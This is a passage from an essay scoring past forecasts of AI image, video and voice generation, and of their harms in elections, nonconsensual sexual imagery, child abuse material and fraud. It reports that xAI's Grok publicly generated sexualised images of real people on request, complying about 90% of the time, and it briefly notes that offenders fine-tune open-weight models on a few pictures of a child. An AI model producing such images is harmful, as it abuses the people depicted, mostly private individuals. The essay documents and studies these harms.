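The result was close, though. Surge AI counted nine good pictures out of ten for the cat, two for the farmer and none for the other three scenes, but two of the astronaut pictures nearly qualified. Chen tested his judgement on these two by asking people who hadn't seen the prompt what the pictures showed. One described a fox floating in front of the astronaut, and another saw a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth. Their answers support his decision to reject both pictures. But ten pictures is a small sample. A model that draws a scene correctly 10% of the time will produce no good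 pictures in ten tries about 35% of the time, so another batch from the same model might have won the bet.

A year later, the judging had nearly stopped. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, found Imagen 3's pictures fairly convincing but warned that Chen was a very strict grader. Alexander scored an Imagen 3 attempt from that December at three out of five, which would have been enough to settle the bet. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score, so he left the bet open. GPT-4o then got all five scenes right on the first try. One would expect a late jump like this when a picture counts only if every part of it is correct.

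Vitor never gave a probability, so nobody can score his forecast. Alexander won, but his guess of "a few months" was right only by his own early grading of the results. By anyone else's grading, success took at least two and a half years.

### What the bet proves

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won but thinks the win proves little. He objects that the prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them or on pictures made to resemble them. He also argues that success on five prompts doesn't show a general ability to build scenes from parts. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

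Marcus has no direct evidence that OpenAI trained on the prompts, and he concedes that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee. His second complaint is stronger, because Alexander himself found a failure of the same kind when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven in the same image. Five fixed prompts test only one level of difficulty, so a model that passes them can still fail on harder scenes.

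Forecasters concerned with abuse are often right to predict performance at a fixed level of difficulty. Someone forging a clip of a finance director needs one face in one office, and gains nothing from a model that can also draw a bear with the right number of heads. But the forecaster has to choose a test about as hard as the abuse and keep the exact prompts secret.

Marcus also forecast that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He gave no probability and didn't define "easy", but he said he had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which would make a good threshold.

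Other people wrote questions about images that could be settled more easily by counting. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) used a single prompt for an overgrown building with a neon sign reading "Pizza". Its creator would run the prompt five times, producing 20 pictures, and answer "yes" if at least ten spelled the word correctly. In March 2023 only one did, and in December the question resolved No. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* also resolved No, but this didn't mean that progress had stalled, since GPT-4o succeeded on all of Alexander's prompts five months later.

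### Video that looks real

The earliest of the video forecasts is Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #1*, subtitled "Wait, is this video for real?" Its 103 forecasters gave 63%, and it resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.40. The question belongs to a series of three. Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #2* (2016) and Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #3* (2016) opened in April 2016, drew forecasts of 41% and 48%, and also resolved No. (One copy of the video question carries an advertisement for a 2025 forecasting contest with Vox, so it is easy to mistake for a judgement on recent models.)

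Video generators of that period were far from realistic. Vondrick and his colleagues hired 150 online workers to compare clips from their system with real ones, according to Inside Science. In more than 13,000 comparisons, the workers found the generated clips as convincing as the real ones about 20% of the time.

In September 2019, Metaculus asked when a model would produce a realistic two-minute video at a resolution of at least 256 × 256 pixels (*When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video*, 2019). By the time the question closed at the end of 2021, 74 forecasters had answered. Their median date was 29 January 2023, and they gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 31 December 2023. It almost certainly didn't happen by then, since OpenAI showed Sora six weeks later and people were astonished even by the "up to a minute of 1080p video" that Bill Peebles announced in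 a post reproduced in *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025). As a yes-or-no forecast for the end of 2023, the 75% has a Brier score of 0.56.

No system has officially met the condition. The question was still unresolved in August 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 usually make clips of 15 to 30 seconds. Users can join several clips, but the headline question doesn't specify whether that counts.

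The forecasters overestimated the length of generated video and underestimated its sharpness. A 1080p frame has about 32 times as many pixels as a 256 × 256 frame, so at the same frame rate, one minute of Sora contains roughly 16 times as many pixels as the two-minute clip they were waiting for. Developers had used their computing power to make video sharper instead of longer. Making video longer also takes a lot of computing power. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* explains that Sora cuts video into small cubes and coordinates all of them with one another. Going from four seconds to two minutes means 30 times as many cubes and, if the model compares each with every other, about 900 times as many pairs.

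### Animals in motion

The best-documented dispute over criteria concerns a question posted by a Manifold user called Jacy, who asked whether AI would generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025. The clip had to show five seconds of a single animal in action, such as a snake slithering or a whale jumping, and just walking didn't count. If the clip was placed in a compilation of 20 animal clips presented as real, fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers had to suspect it. A developer could pick its best examples, as long as there was more than one.

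After OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, traders on Manifold pushed the price of *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* to 93%. Jacy replied in the comments that none of the Sora clips qualified and that 93% was too high. One clip showed golden retriever puppies half hidden by snow, and another showed a dalmatian that was only walking and passed through some blinds. The price had fallen to 48% by mid-December, and the question resolved No on 31 December. A forecast of 93% has a Brier score of 0.86, and a forecast of 48% has a score of 0.23.

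Video models improved over those ten months while the price fell by nearly half. The approaching deadline explains part of the drop, and the rest probably came from traders learning how Jacy would judge.

Jacy then reopened the question for 2025, and Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* also resolved No, on 30 January 2026, after traders had submitted dozens of clips from Veo 3.1 and Sora. Jacy explained each rejection. A wildlife film made with Veo 3.1 had some of the best movement but was nearly all walking. A goat attacked by a snow leopard moved like a rag doll. A snake in a desert came closest, but its movement was too short and too simple. Jacy rejected a clip of a jumping whale for lasting less than five seconds, which was harsh because the rules gave a jumping whale as an example and a real one is in the air for only a few seconds.

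Eight days before that verdict, Runway had published a test in which most viewers couldn't reliably spot generated clips and did especially badly on animals. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Runway's clips started from a frame of real footage, whereas Jacy's were generated from text. Runway also counted every viewer who scored below its pass mark as fooled, while Jacy looked for faults in each clip and could pause it.

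Nobody ran the test with 20 clips and casual viewers, and it would have been hard to run fairly. Runway's viewers knew that some clips were fake and called 42% of the real ones fake, so real footage would also have failed the 10% limit under those conditions. Jacy had already warned that the result would depend on how much people were thinking about AI at the time.

Manifold's question *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* was still open in March 2026, at 68%. Its title is much stronger than its conditions. It resolves "yes" if its creator knows of no method of analysing a finished clip that misses fewer than 15% of deepfakes and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of real clips, so it could resolve "yes" while software still catches five fakes out of six. A detector exactly at the 15% limits has a sensitivity of about 2.1, compared with 0.77 for the viewers in the DF26 experiment.

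### Sora's release and AI-made films

Two months after OpenAI showed Sora, Metaculus posted the question *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024). In an early copy of the page, 15 forecasters gave a median release date of 9 February 2025 and a 25% chance of release by 22 December 2024. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, two months before the median. This was a decent forecast and by far the closest of the video forecasts, but the question was easier because the model already existed and forecasters only had to predict when OpenAI would release it.

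A Brier score doesn't reflect how close such a forecast came. Taken as a 25% chance of release by 22 December, the forecast scores 0.56, the same as the forecast of a two-minute video, which was wrong by years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Forecasting AI Progress*. If someone gives a high probability that an event will happen by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the score is bad even though most people would call the forecast good. Zhang and colleagues recommend working with a whole curve of probabilities over time, so that the score takes into account how near the miss was.

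In October 2025, ten months after the release, Metaculus still listed the Sora question as open, with an estimate of "after 30 December 2025". A researcher who collected that figure without its history would conclude that forecasters had been wrong by more than a year.

Forecasts about films have so far been cautious. In 2023 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+* asked whether a major streaming service would release an AI-generated film or episode of at least 20 minutes before 1 September. An AI-written script wasn't enough to qualify, but a series of still images could qualify if the makers had used text-to-video tools. The last crowd forecast was 1%, and nothing qualified. That gave a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but the outcome was easy to predict because the question covered only a few months.

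Alexander asked Manifold's traders whether an AI will be able to make a full, high-quality film from a short prompt by early 2028. Sora raised their estimate from about 30% to about 40%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). That multiplied the odds by about 1.6, a modest update for the field's biggest surprise until then. By April 2026 the estimate had fallen to 26%, below its level before Sora, according to Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed it at 32% in June.

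In March, shortly before the April price, OpenAI had announced that it would close Sora. An automated trader on Manifold called the closure "a major negative signal" and argued that a coherent two-hour story needs abilities that longer clips won't supply. A human trader answered that nothing showed OpenAI had given up video research. Although the closure is decent evidence about what companies will pay for, it is weak evidence about what a model could do, and a film would count even if it were never released. FutureSearch's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* also calls success "highly improbable", partly because film-makers want tools they can steer.

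In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) was June 2029, with the middle half of the probability between January 2027 and July 2038. A film needs a distributor and a willing audience as well as a capable model to reach first place on a streaming service, so a regulator could learn little about video generation from even a precise forecast.

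### What AI researchers expected

These questions hardly cover voice. The best early forecasts of it come from surveys of researchers begun in 2016 by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting. Respondents gave dates for specific milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded their answers and compared them with those from a 2022 repeat of the survey.

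| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Alexander's grade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a passage aloud so that nobody can tell it from a human | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Transcribe varied accents as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, or not yet |
| Turn a video of a scene into video from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021, or not yet |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not yet |
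| Compose a song that passes for Taylor Swift's | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet |

Transcription and new-angle video each have two grades because Alexander marks both as achieved in his table of the 2016 forecasts and as not achieved in his table of the 2022 ones. The 2016 panel's forecasts were four and five years too late by the first table's grades, and still open by the second's. An error of a few years in such a survey doesn't mean much if a careful grader can give conflicting grades in the same essay.

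The time spans in these forecasts look suspiciously round. All five answers from 2016 are exactly ten years ahead, and four of the five from 2022 are exactly five years ahead. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard but possible task. Across all 32 milestones, the typical forecast moved three years later between the two surveys, half the six-year shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years. The media forecasts mostly moved one year later, so they were steadier than most.

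Small changes in wording changed the answers considerably. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting images of unfamiliar objects said 2020, but those asked for the probability by 2026 also said 50%. Forecasts also didn't move steadily in one direction between surveys. The 296 researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about AI writing a Top 40 song than the 2016 panel, but the 2022 panel was more pessimistic than either, even though the technology had improved throughout.

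The full wording of the speech milestone, printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, requires that an expert listener be unable to tell the recording from a voice actor's. The paper also defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A milestone can therefore count as met a year before any model can do the task, and nobody outside the laboratories would know.

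By those standards, the 2016 forecast for speech looks about right, and possibly a little late. Cloned voices were already fooling many ordinary listeners in tests by Queen Mary University of London and by Barrington and colleagues. An expert comparing a long dramatic reading with a voice actor's might still hear a difference, but the standard required only that a laboratory could close that gap within a year.

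Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom answered on each task. After a year that included ChatGPT's release, the average date for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier. But 15 of the 18 tasks they compare with 2016 had later dates than the 2016 panel gave. The 2022 panel greatly underestimated progress in language. ChatGPT, released three months after that survey ended, met five milestones that the panel had placed four to ten years away.

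### Who was early and who was late

These are the forecasts that have both a probability and a usable outcome. The two forecasts of dates appear as yes-or-no forecasts of whether the event would happen by one of their quartile dates.

| Forecast | Date of the figure | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video that passes for real | About 2016 | 63% | No | 0.40 |
| Two-minute realistic video by the end of 2023 | December 2021 | 75% | Almost certainly not | 0.56 |
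| Image model wins Alexander's bet in 2023 (Metaculus) | Probably December 2023 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| The same (prediction market) | Undated | 62% | No | 0.38 |
| AI-made film or episode on a major streamer by September 2023 | 2023 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Realistic animal movement before 2025 | Early 2024 | 93% | No | 0.86 |
| The same | December 2024 | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| Public release of Sora by 22 December 2024 | 2024 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |

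Crowds mostly overestimated how much would happen by a question's deadline. Four separate yes-or-no questions in the table have a final or only known probability: 63%, 90%, 1% and 48%. None of the four events happened. If the probabilities had been accurate, about two would have been expected, and the chance of none was about 2%. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time. Using the price of 93% instead of 48% raises the average to 0.52, so the crowd's measured accuracy depends heavily on which day's forecast is used.

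Researchers who named a year tended to err in the opposite direction, at least in 2022. Part of the difference is probably due to the circumstances in which each group made its forecasts. Manifold's traders bought at 93% in the days after an exciting demonstration, with the best clips, chosen by OpenAI, fresh in their minds. The researchers were answering a survey about four unfamiliar tasks and had no particular reason to think about the newest model.

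### How much the judges explain

A forecaster who answers such a question is predicting two things at once, what the model will do and what the judge will accept:

P(question resolves yes) = P(model can do it) × P(judge accepts it, if the model can)

Suppose a trader was 95% sure that some model would satisfy a reasonable reading of Alexander's terms during 2023, but gave Chen only a 65% chance of agreeing. The right price would have been 62%. A trader who ignored the chance that Chen would disagree would have bid 95%. Later readers can't tell from the price alone which of the two probabilities the crowd got wrong.

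Strict marking explains a good part of the miss on Alexander's bet, since DALL·E 3 needed only one more scene and a lenient judge could have accepted one of the astronaut images. It also explains much of the miss on animals in 2025, when at least one clip failed mainly because it was too short. It explains less about February 2024, since one of the clips traders proposed showed a dalmatian walking through solid blinds, and the rules had excluded walking from the start. Lenient marking would not have changed the result for the two-minute forecast for 2023 or the forecast of convincing video from 2016, because nothing came close.

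A forecast's result is more useful when the judge publishes the reasons for it. According to Jacy's comments, in early 2026 walking looked good, but contact between two animals still looked wrong. Those details would help someone trying to predict convincing footage of a street fight more than the "No" alone.

A single judge is cheap, and most of these questions had play money or $100 at stake. For a question that a government or a bank relies on, it would be worth paying for a test closer to Surge AI's blind tests, in which people describe a picture before they know what it should contain. The judge could also grade a dozen existing clips before the question opens, so that forecasters know the standard. The Pizza question avoided most of these judging problems by asking for a count.

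### A small and lopsided sample

Every yes-or-no question here resolved No, including the two about Midjourney and OpenAI's image models, so these questions can't show whether forecasters also give low probabilities to events that do happen. Someone who answered 0% to everything would have had a perfect record but been useless as a source of warning. People tend to write questions about things that models can't yet do, with deadlines a year or so away, which favours No from the start.

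The forecasts also overlap, because Alexander made the image bet, wrote the question about films and graded the researchers' surveys. His interests therefore shape a large part of the record. Bets that end in a public quarrel are remembered because people write about them, while hundreds of duller questions go unread or, like the one on Sora's release, unresolved. Some of the crowd forecasts also came from very few people.

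AI forecasting in general looks somewhat better in larger collections of forecasts. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The community beat a simple statistical rule in both groups, but its advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large (0.88 against 1.25 on Grilo's measure). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in 2025 predicted benchmark scores about right but underestimated companies' revenue. Scoring benchmark forecasts requires little human judgment, which may be one reason they did better.

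None of these questions were about when a video model would produce its own speech or a voice model would be able to copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio.

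## Past forecasts of harm against what happened

In the summer of 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that deepfakes were probably less than five years from fooling "the untrained ear and eye", according to InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*. This capability forecast came true early. Two years later, viewers in Korshunov and Marcel's experiment caught only 24% of the best face swaps. Others predicted that such fakes would upset elections, which did not happen. A forecaster of harm has to predict what the model can do, who will use it, against whom, and whether it will serve them better than their existing methods.

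### Elections

According to IEEE Spectrum, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a bet in June 2018 with Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics and governance of AI. Crootof would win if, by the end of the year, a political deepfake passed two million views before anyone debunked it. Neither gave a probability, but the bet had a quantity, a threshold and a deadline, which is more than most forecasts of harm have.

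Hwang won the bet. In *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (December 2018), he noted that deepfakes had played no part in the midterm elections and predicted that they would make no significant appearance in 2020 either. "Significant" is a much vaguer test than two million views, but he was right on any fair reading. *Meme Warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021) singles out one fake from the 2020 campaign, a viral video that seemed to show Joe Biden wearing a wire in a debate, though the wire was a crease in his shirt. Twitter and Facebook had both written rules against deepfakes early in 2020, and neither appears to have used them.

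Alex Stamos, who had recently left his job as Facebook's head of security, made a more informative forecast than Hwang's in November 2018. He expected mislabelled videos to be a much bigger problem than doctored ones for the foreseeable future, as The Verge (2018) reported. A platform could have acted on this forecast because it included what people would use instead of deepfakes, while Hwang had said only that deepfakes wouldn't matter much.

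The warnings returned before the 2024 elections, when the tools were far better. McKenzie reported in *Is That Real?* (2023) that political experts at the University of Virginia feared campaigns would release last-minute deepfakes to change a result. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and named AI as a reason.

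*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines all 78 cases that Wired's AI Elections Project collected from elections around the world in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to read out typed messages, and Venezuelan journalists used invented presenters to avoid government reprisals. Four of the other 39 were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

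Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each deceptive case, making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in its collection of misinformation about the American election. A cheap fake is a misleading clip made by ordinary means, such as slowing down a speech or cutting out the word "not". In Bangladesh, the ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes was more than twenty to one.

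These figures have two weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast, and both the intent and the costs are their estimates. The database also includes only cases that journalists noticed. A second list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries over a somewhat longer period, so the true number is uncertain. Neither list suggests the wave that people had feared.

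One can also explain the early failures by saying that the technology simply wasn't ready. An article in the AI Incident Database argues that up to the 2022 midterms, convincing deepfakes were still too hard to make. This may well be true of video in 2018. It works less well for 2024, when a New Orleans magician cloned Biden's voice for a robocall that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. He said the recording took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Anyone could have copied him, and the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. (The $6 million fine for the consultant who hired him may have had something to do with that.)

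### Why better fakes changed so little

Making a false clip is a small part of the cost of deceiving voters with it. If a campaign spends $50,000 spreading the clip and AI cuts the cost of making it from $300 to $1, the whole operation becomes about 0.6% cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan argued before 2024 that distribution is the bottleneck, and the arithmetic supports them as long as the clip has to reach a large audience.

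A more realistic fake would still be useful to a deceiver if people believed it more readily. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes they made with a professional actor and industry partners. Viewers found the deepfakes about as credible as the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. They also often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Viewers' willingness to believe a story can therefore matter more than how realistic the video is.

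The word "deepfake" may have misled people. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed defenders (fact-checkers, journalists and officials) in Taiwan and India, and creators (influencers and political consultants who make AI content) in India. They found that the word had too much influence on what the defenders expected and which countermeasures they prioritized. The defenders were preparing for deception, while many of the Indian creators used AI openly to flatter or mock a candidate.

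Michael Osborne, an AI researcher at Oxford, was among those who changed their minds. In late 2023 he criticised people who played down deepfakes, but he later compared AI's contribution to misinformation with a snowball's contribution to the ocean, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy*.

The sceptics' good record covers 2018 to 2024, before Veo 3 could generate speech and Sora 2 brought AI-generated video to a phone app. Later cases may be no easier to judge. Opponents of Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie used an AI video against him in a primary that he lost. A writer for The Fulcrum thought that Donald Trump's endorsement of his rival and tens of millions of dollars in outside spending probably mattered more, and called the video's effect on the result "honestly unknowable". A forecast that "a deepfake will decide an election" may therefore never resolve,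 whereas Crootof and Hwang could at least look up the number of views.

### Sexual images made without consent

A person who wants to humiliate a classmate or a colleague may only need to reach thirty people who all know the victim, and can send them a picture for free. Almost the only obstacle is the effort of making the picture, so abuse can grow very quickly when AI removes that effort.

In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that deepfakes could be used for sexual exploitation as well as to threaten elections. A year later the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. But most public debate in those years was about presidents. Deepfakes had been hurting women since 2017, yet anyone who judged the danger by the 2018 and 2020 elections would have concluded that it hadn't arrived.

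The largest episode so far involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. On 4 August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode that produced nudity. Ten days later fifteen organisations signed the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). They had tested the product on 11 August and found that it did not offer the spicy mode for uploaded photographs. They called lifting this limit "a small moderation choice" that xAI could make at any time, and predicted that it "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

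This was a good conditional forecast. It named the decision to watch and the harm that would follow, though it gave no date or probability. In December xAI built its editing tools into X, where any user could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, four and a half months after the letter, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The match isn't exact, since the organisations had worried about nude videos and most of the results were still pictures of people in bikinis or underwear.

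The organisations had sent their letter to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, not to xAI. Even so, three experts accused the company of disregarding warnings from outside campaigners, including this letter, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). The clearest direct warnings came from inside the company. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that the bot complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views.

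That 90% came from ordinary use, months before the surge. Although nobody had commissioned a safeguard test, the figure was close to the result of one, and it measured what mattered. But for most of 2025 xAI's safety team had two or three people, and X's safety staff struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI.

X also had a legal duty to forecast harm, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". This is probably one of the worst forecasts in the record, even though X had better information than any of the outsiders who predicted the harm correctly.

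### What people counted on X

Four groups of researchers and reporters measured the surge, and their figures differ mainly because they counted different things.

| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
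| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of adults or children |
| Reuters | 102 requests | Ten minutes on 2 January | Grok fully complied with at least 21 |

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, fourteen times as many. The newspaper estimated that 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% of the images from a slightly longer period, or about three million, were sexualised.

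The most quoted figure, the group's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is based on 101 images in the sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the definition used affects the estimate more than sampling error does. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report by the research group AI Forensics, reports that a manual check of a sample of the same size found 30 images of very young women or girls in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. The two samples cover different days, so neither figure disproves the other, but a forecaster shouldn't treat 23,000 as a precise count. Vergnolle makes the stronger claim of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and the sexualised images as abuse.

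It is also uncertain how many of the images were made without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, so the three million must include some pictures that people requested of themselves or of invented characters. Bouchaud's data suggest that such requests were not the usual case. Of the replies in which users summoned Grok for any purpose, 97.5% were under somebody else's post. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, and about a third of those figures were politicians. The typical victim was therefore a private person, and the debate about deepfakes had mostly overlooked private people.

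None of this required a capability jump. Programs that digitally undress people had existed for years on niche websites and Telegram channels, where using them usually took some effort or payment. Access and distribution changed, because the tool was now free, was on a network with a huge audience, and published its output under the victim's own post. A forecaster would have had months of warning from xAI's product decisions but none from image benchmarks.

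Product decisions also reduced the harm. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests to show real people in revealing clothes. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), although users could still get far more explicit pictures from Grok's own website and app. The European ban on "nudification" tools came eleven months later.

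### Child sexual abuse imagery

In June 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn reported that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the offender communities they had examined. They expected the share to grow as the tools improved. In October the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, published a month-long study of one dark-web forum. Its analysts judged that 2,978 of the 11,108 AI images they assessed broke British law, and that 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat as photographs (Munoz Aroca, *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge*, 2023). The charity's announcement, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (IWF, 2023), included a warning that such abuse threatened to "overwhelm" the internet.

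The growth came, but its size depends on the unit:

| Period | Reports with illegal AI images | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | Not in the series | Not in the series |
| 2024 | 245 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | Not in the series | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | Not in the series | 6,310 | Not in the count |

The numbers of reports come from IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. A report is usually a web page and may hold one image or hundreds. The 2023 figure excludes the forum study, which alone had found thousands of images. The 2024 figure for images is inferred from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, which counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,040 for 2024, nearly all of them still images.

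Growth varied widely depending on what was counted. Reports rose by 380% from 2023 to 2024. From 2024 to 2025, realistic items of all kinds rose by 14%, while videos rose more than 260-fold from a tiny base. Realistic still images apparently fell by about a third over the same period, which few people would have predicted, and then recovered. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a total of 6,310 for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 for all of 2025, though the charity's own page gives 4,586 for 2025. A 2023 forecast that "AI abuse imagery will double by 2025" could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on the measure used.

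"Overwhelm" can't be scored, but the proportions give some indication. The 3,443 AI videos were about 5% of the criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) still describes AI material as a comparatively small part of the whole. But 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other videos.

The counts probably fall further below the true number as the models improve. The charity's analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the real victim whose face it shows. If they don't recognise the child, they may record a generated image as a photograph. The figures also depend on where the analysts look and how much time they have, so they don't measure how much of this material exists.

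One source avoids part of this problem because its reports come from the victims. Children in Britain can ask a service called Report Remove to take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked or altered, against 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The yearly rate roughly doubled, though some of the increase may be because more children know about the service.

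For video, there was a clear warning about a year before photorealistic abuse material appeared. In early 2024 analysts found face swaps that put known victims into adult pornography, and soon afterwards a fully synthetic video that looked like a choppy series of photographs. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* calls this "our first warning about the direction of generative AI". By 2025 analysts were seeing photorealistic videos of known victims in new scenes. Capable open-weight video models such as Wan 2.1 appeared in the same period, which may explain the timing, although the counts can't show which models offenders used.

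A forecast that failed for elections worked here because the link between capability and harm is much shorter. Offenders don't have to persuade anyone or reach a large audience, and they already had forums in which to share what they made. They also customise open-weight models. With a method called low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small part of a model, an offender can teach it to depict a specific child from as few as 20 pictures in 15 minutes. In the terms of the earlier formula, P(harm if capability) was close to 1, so a forecast of the capability was nearly a forecast of the harm. (Investigators had to learn this from finished material, because the law did not let British developers and charities test the models for it.)

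### Fraud by cloned voice and face

Fraud lies between these cases, because a fraudster has to deceive someone, as a propagandist does, but one person is enough. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes reported that criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Techlicious distinguishes this case from political fakes that circulate in public, where people can debunk them within minutes. The Arup case is the largest known fraud described as a live deepfake, but the Hong Kong police thought the criminals had prepared the footage in advance, which is easier than generating it during a call.

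These cases show that Europol and the technology assessors were right to expect such fraud, but they don't show how much of it there is. In the best-known numerical forecast, the consultancy Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from about $12 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, an increase of roughly 32% a year.

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 33% in the first year of Deloitte's forecast, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. The increase seems consistent with the forecast but doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the totals cover every kind of online crime and the 2024 report sorts complaints by type of scam, not by whether the criminal used AI. Some of these crimes, such as fake investment schemes, may need only a website and someone to write to the victims. Business email compromise,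 in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for $2.8 billion of the 2024 total, and it already caused large losses before voice cloning became cheap.

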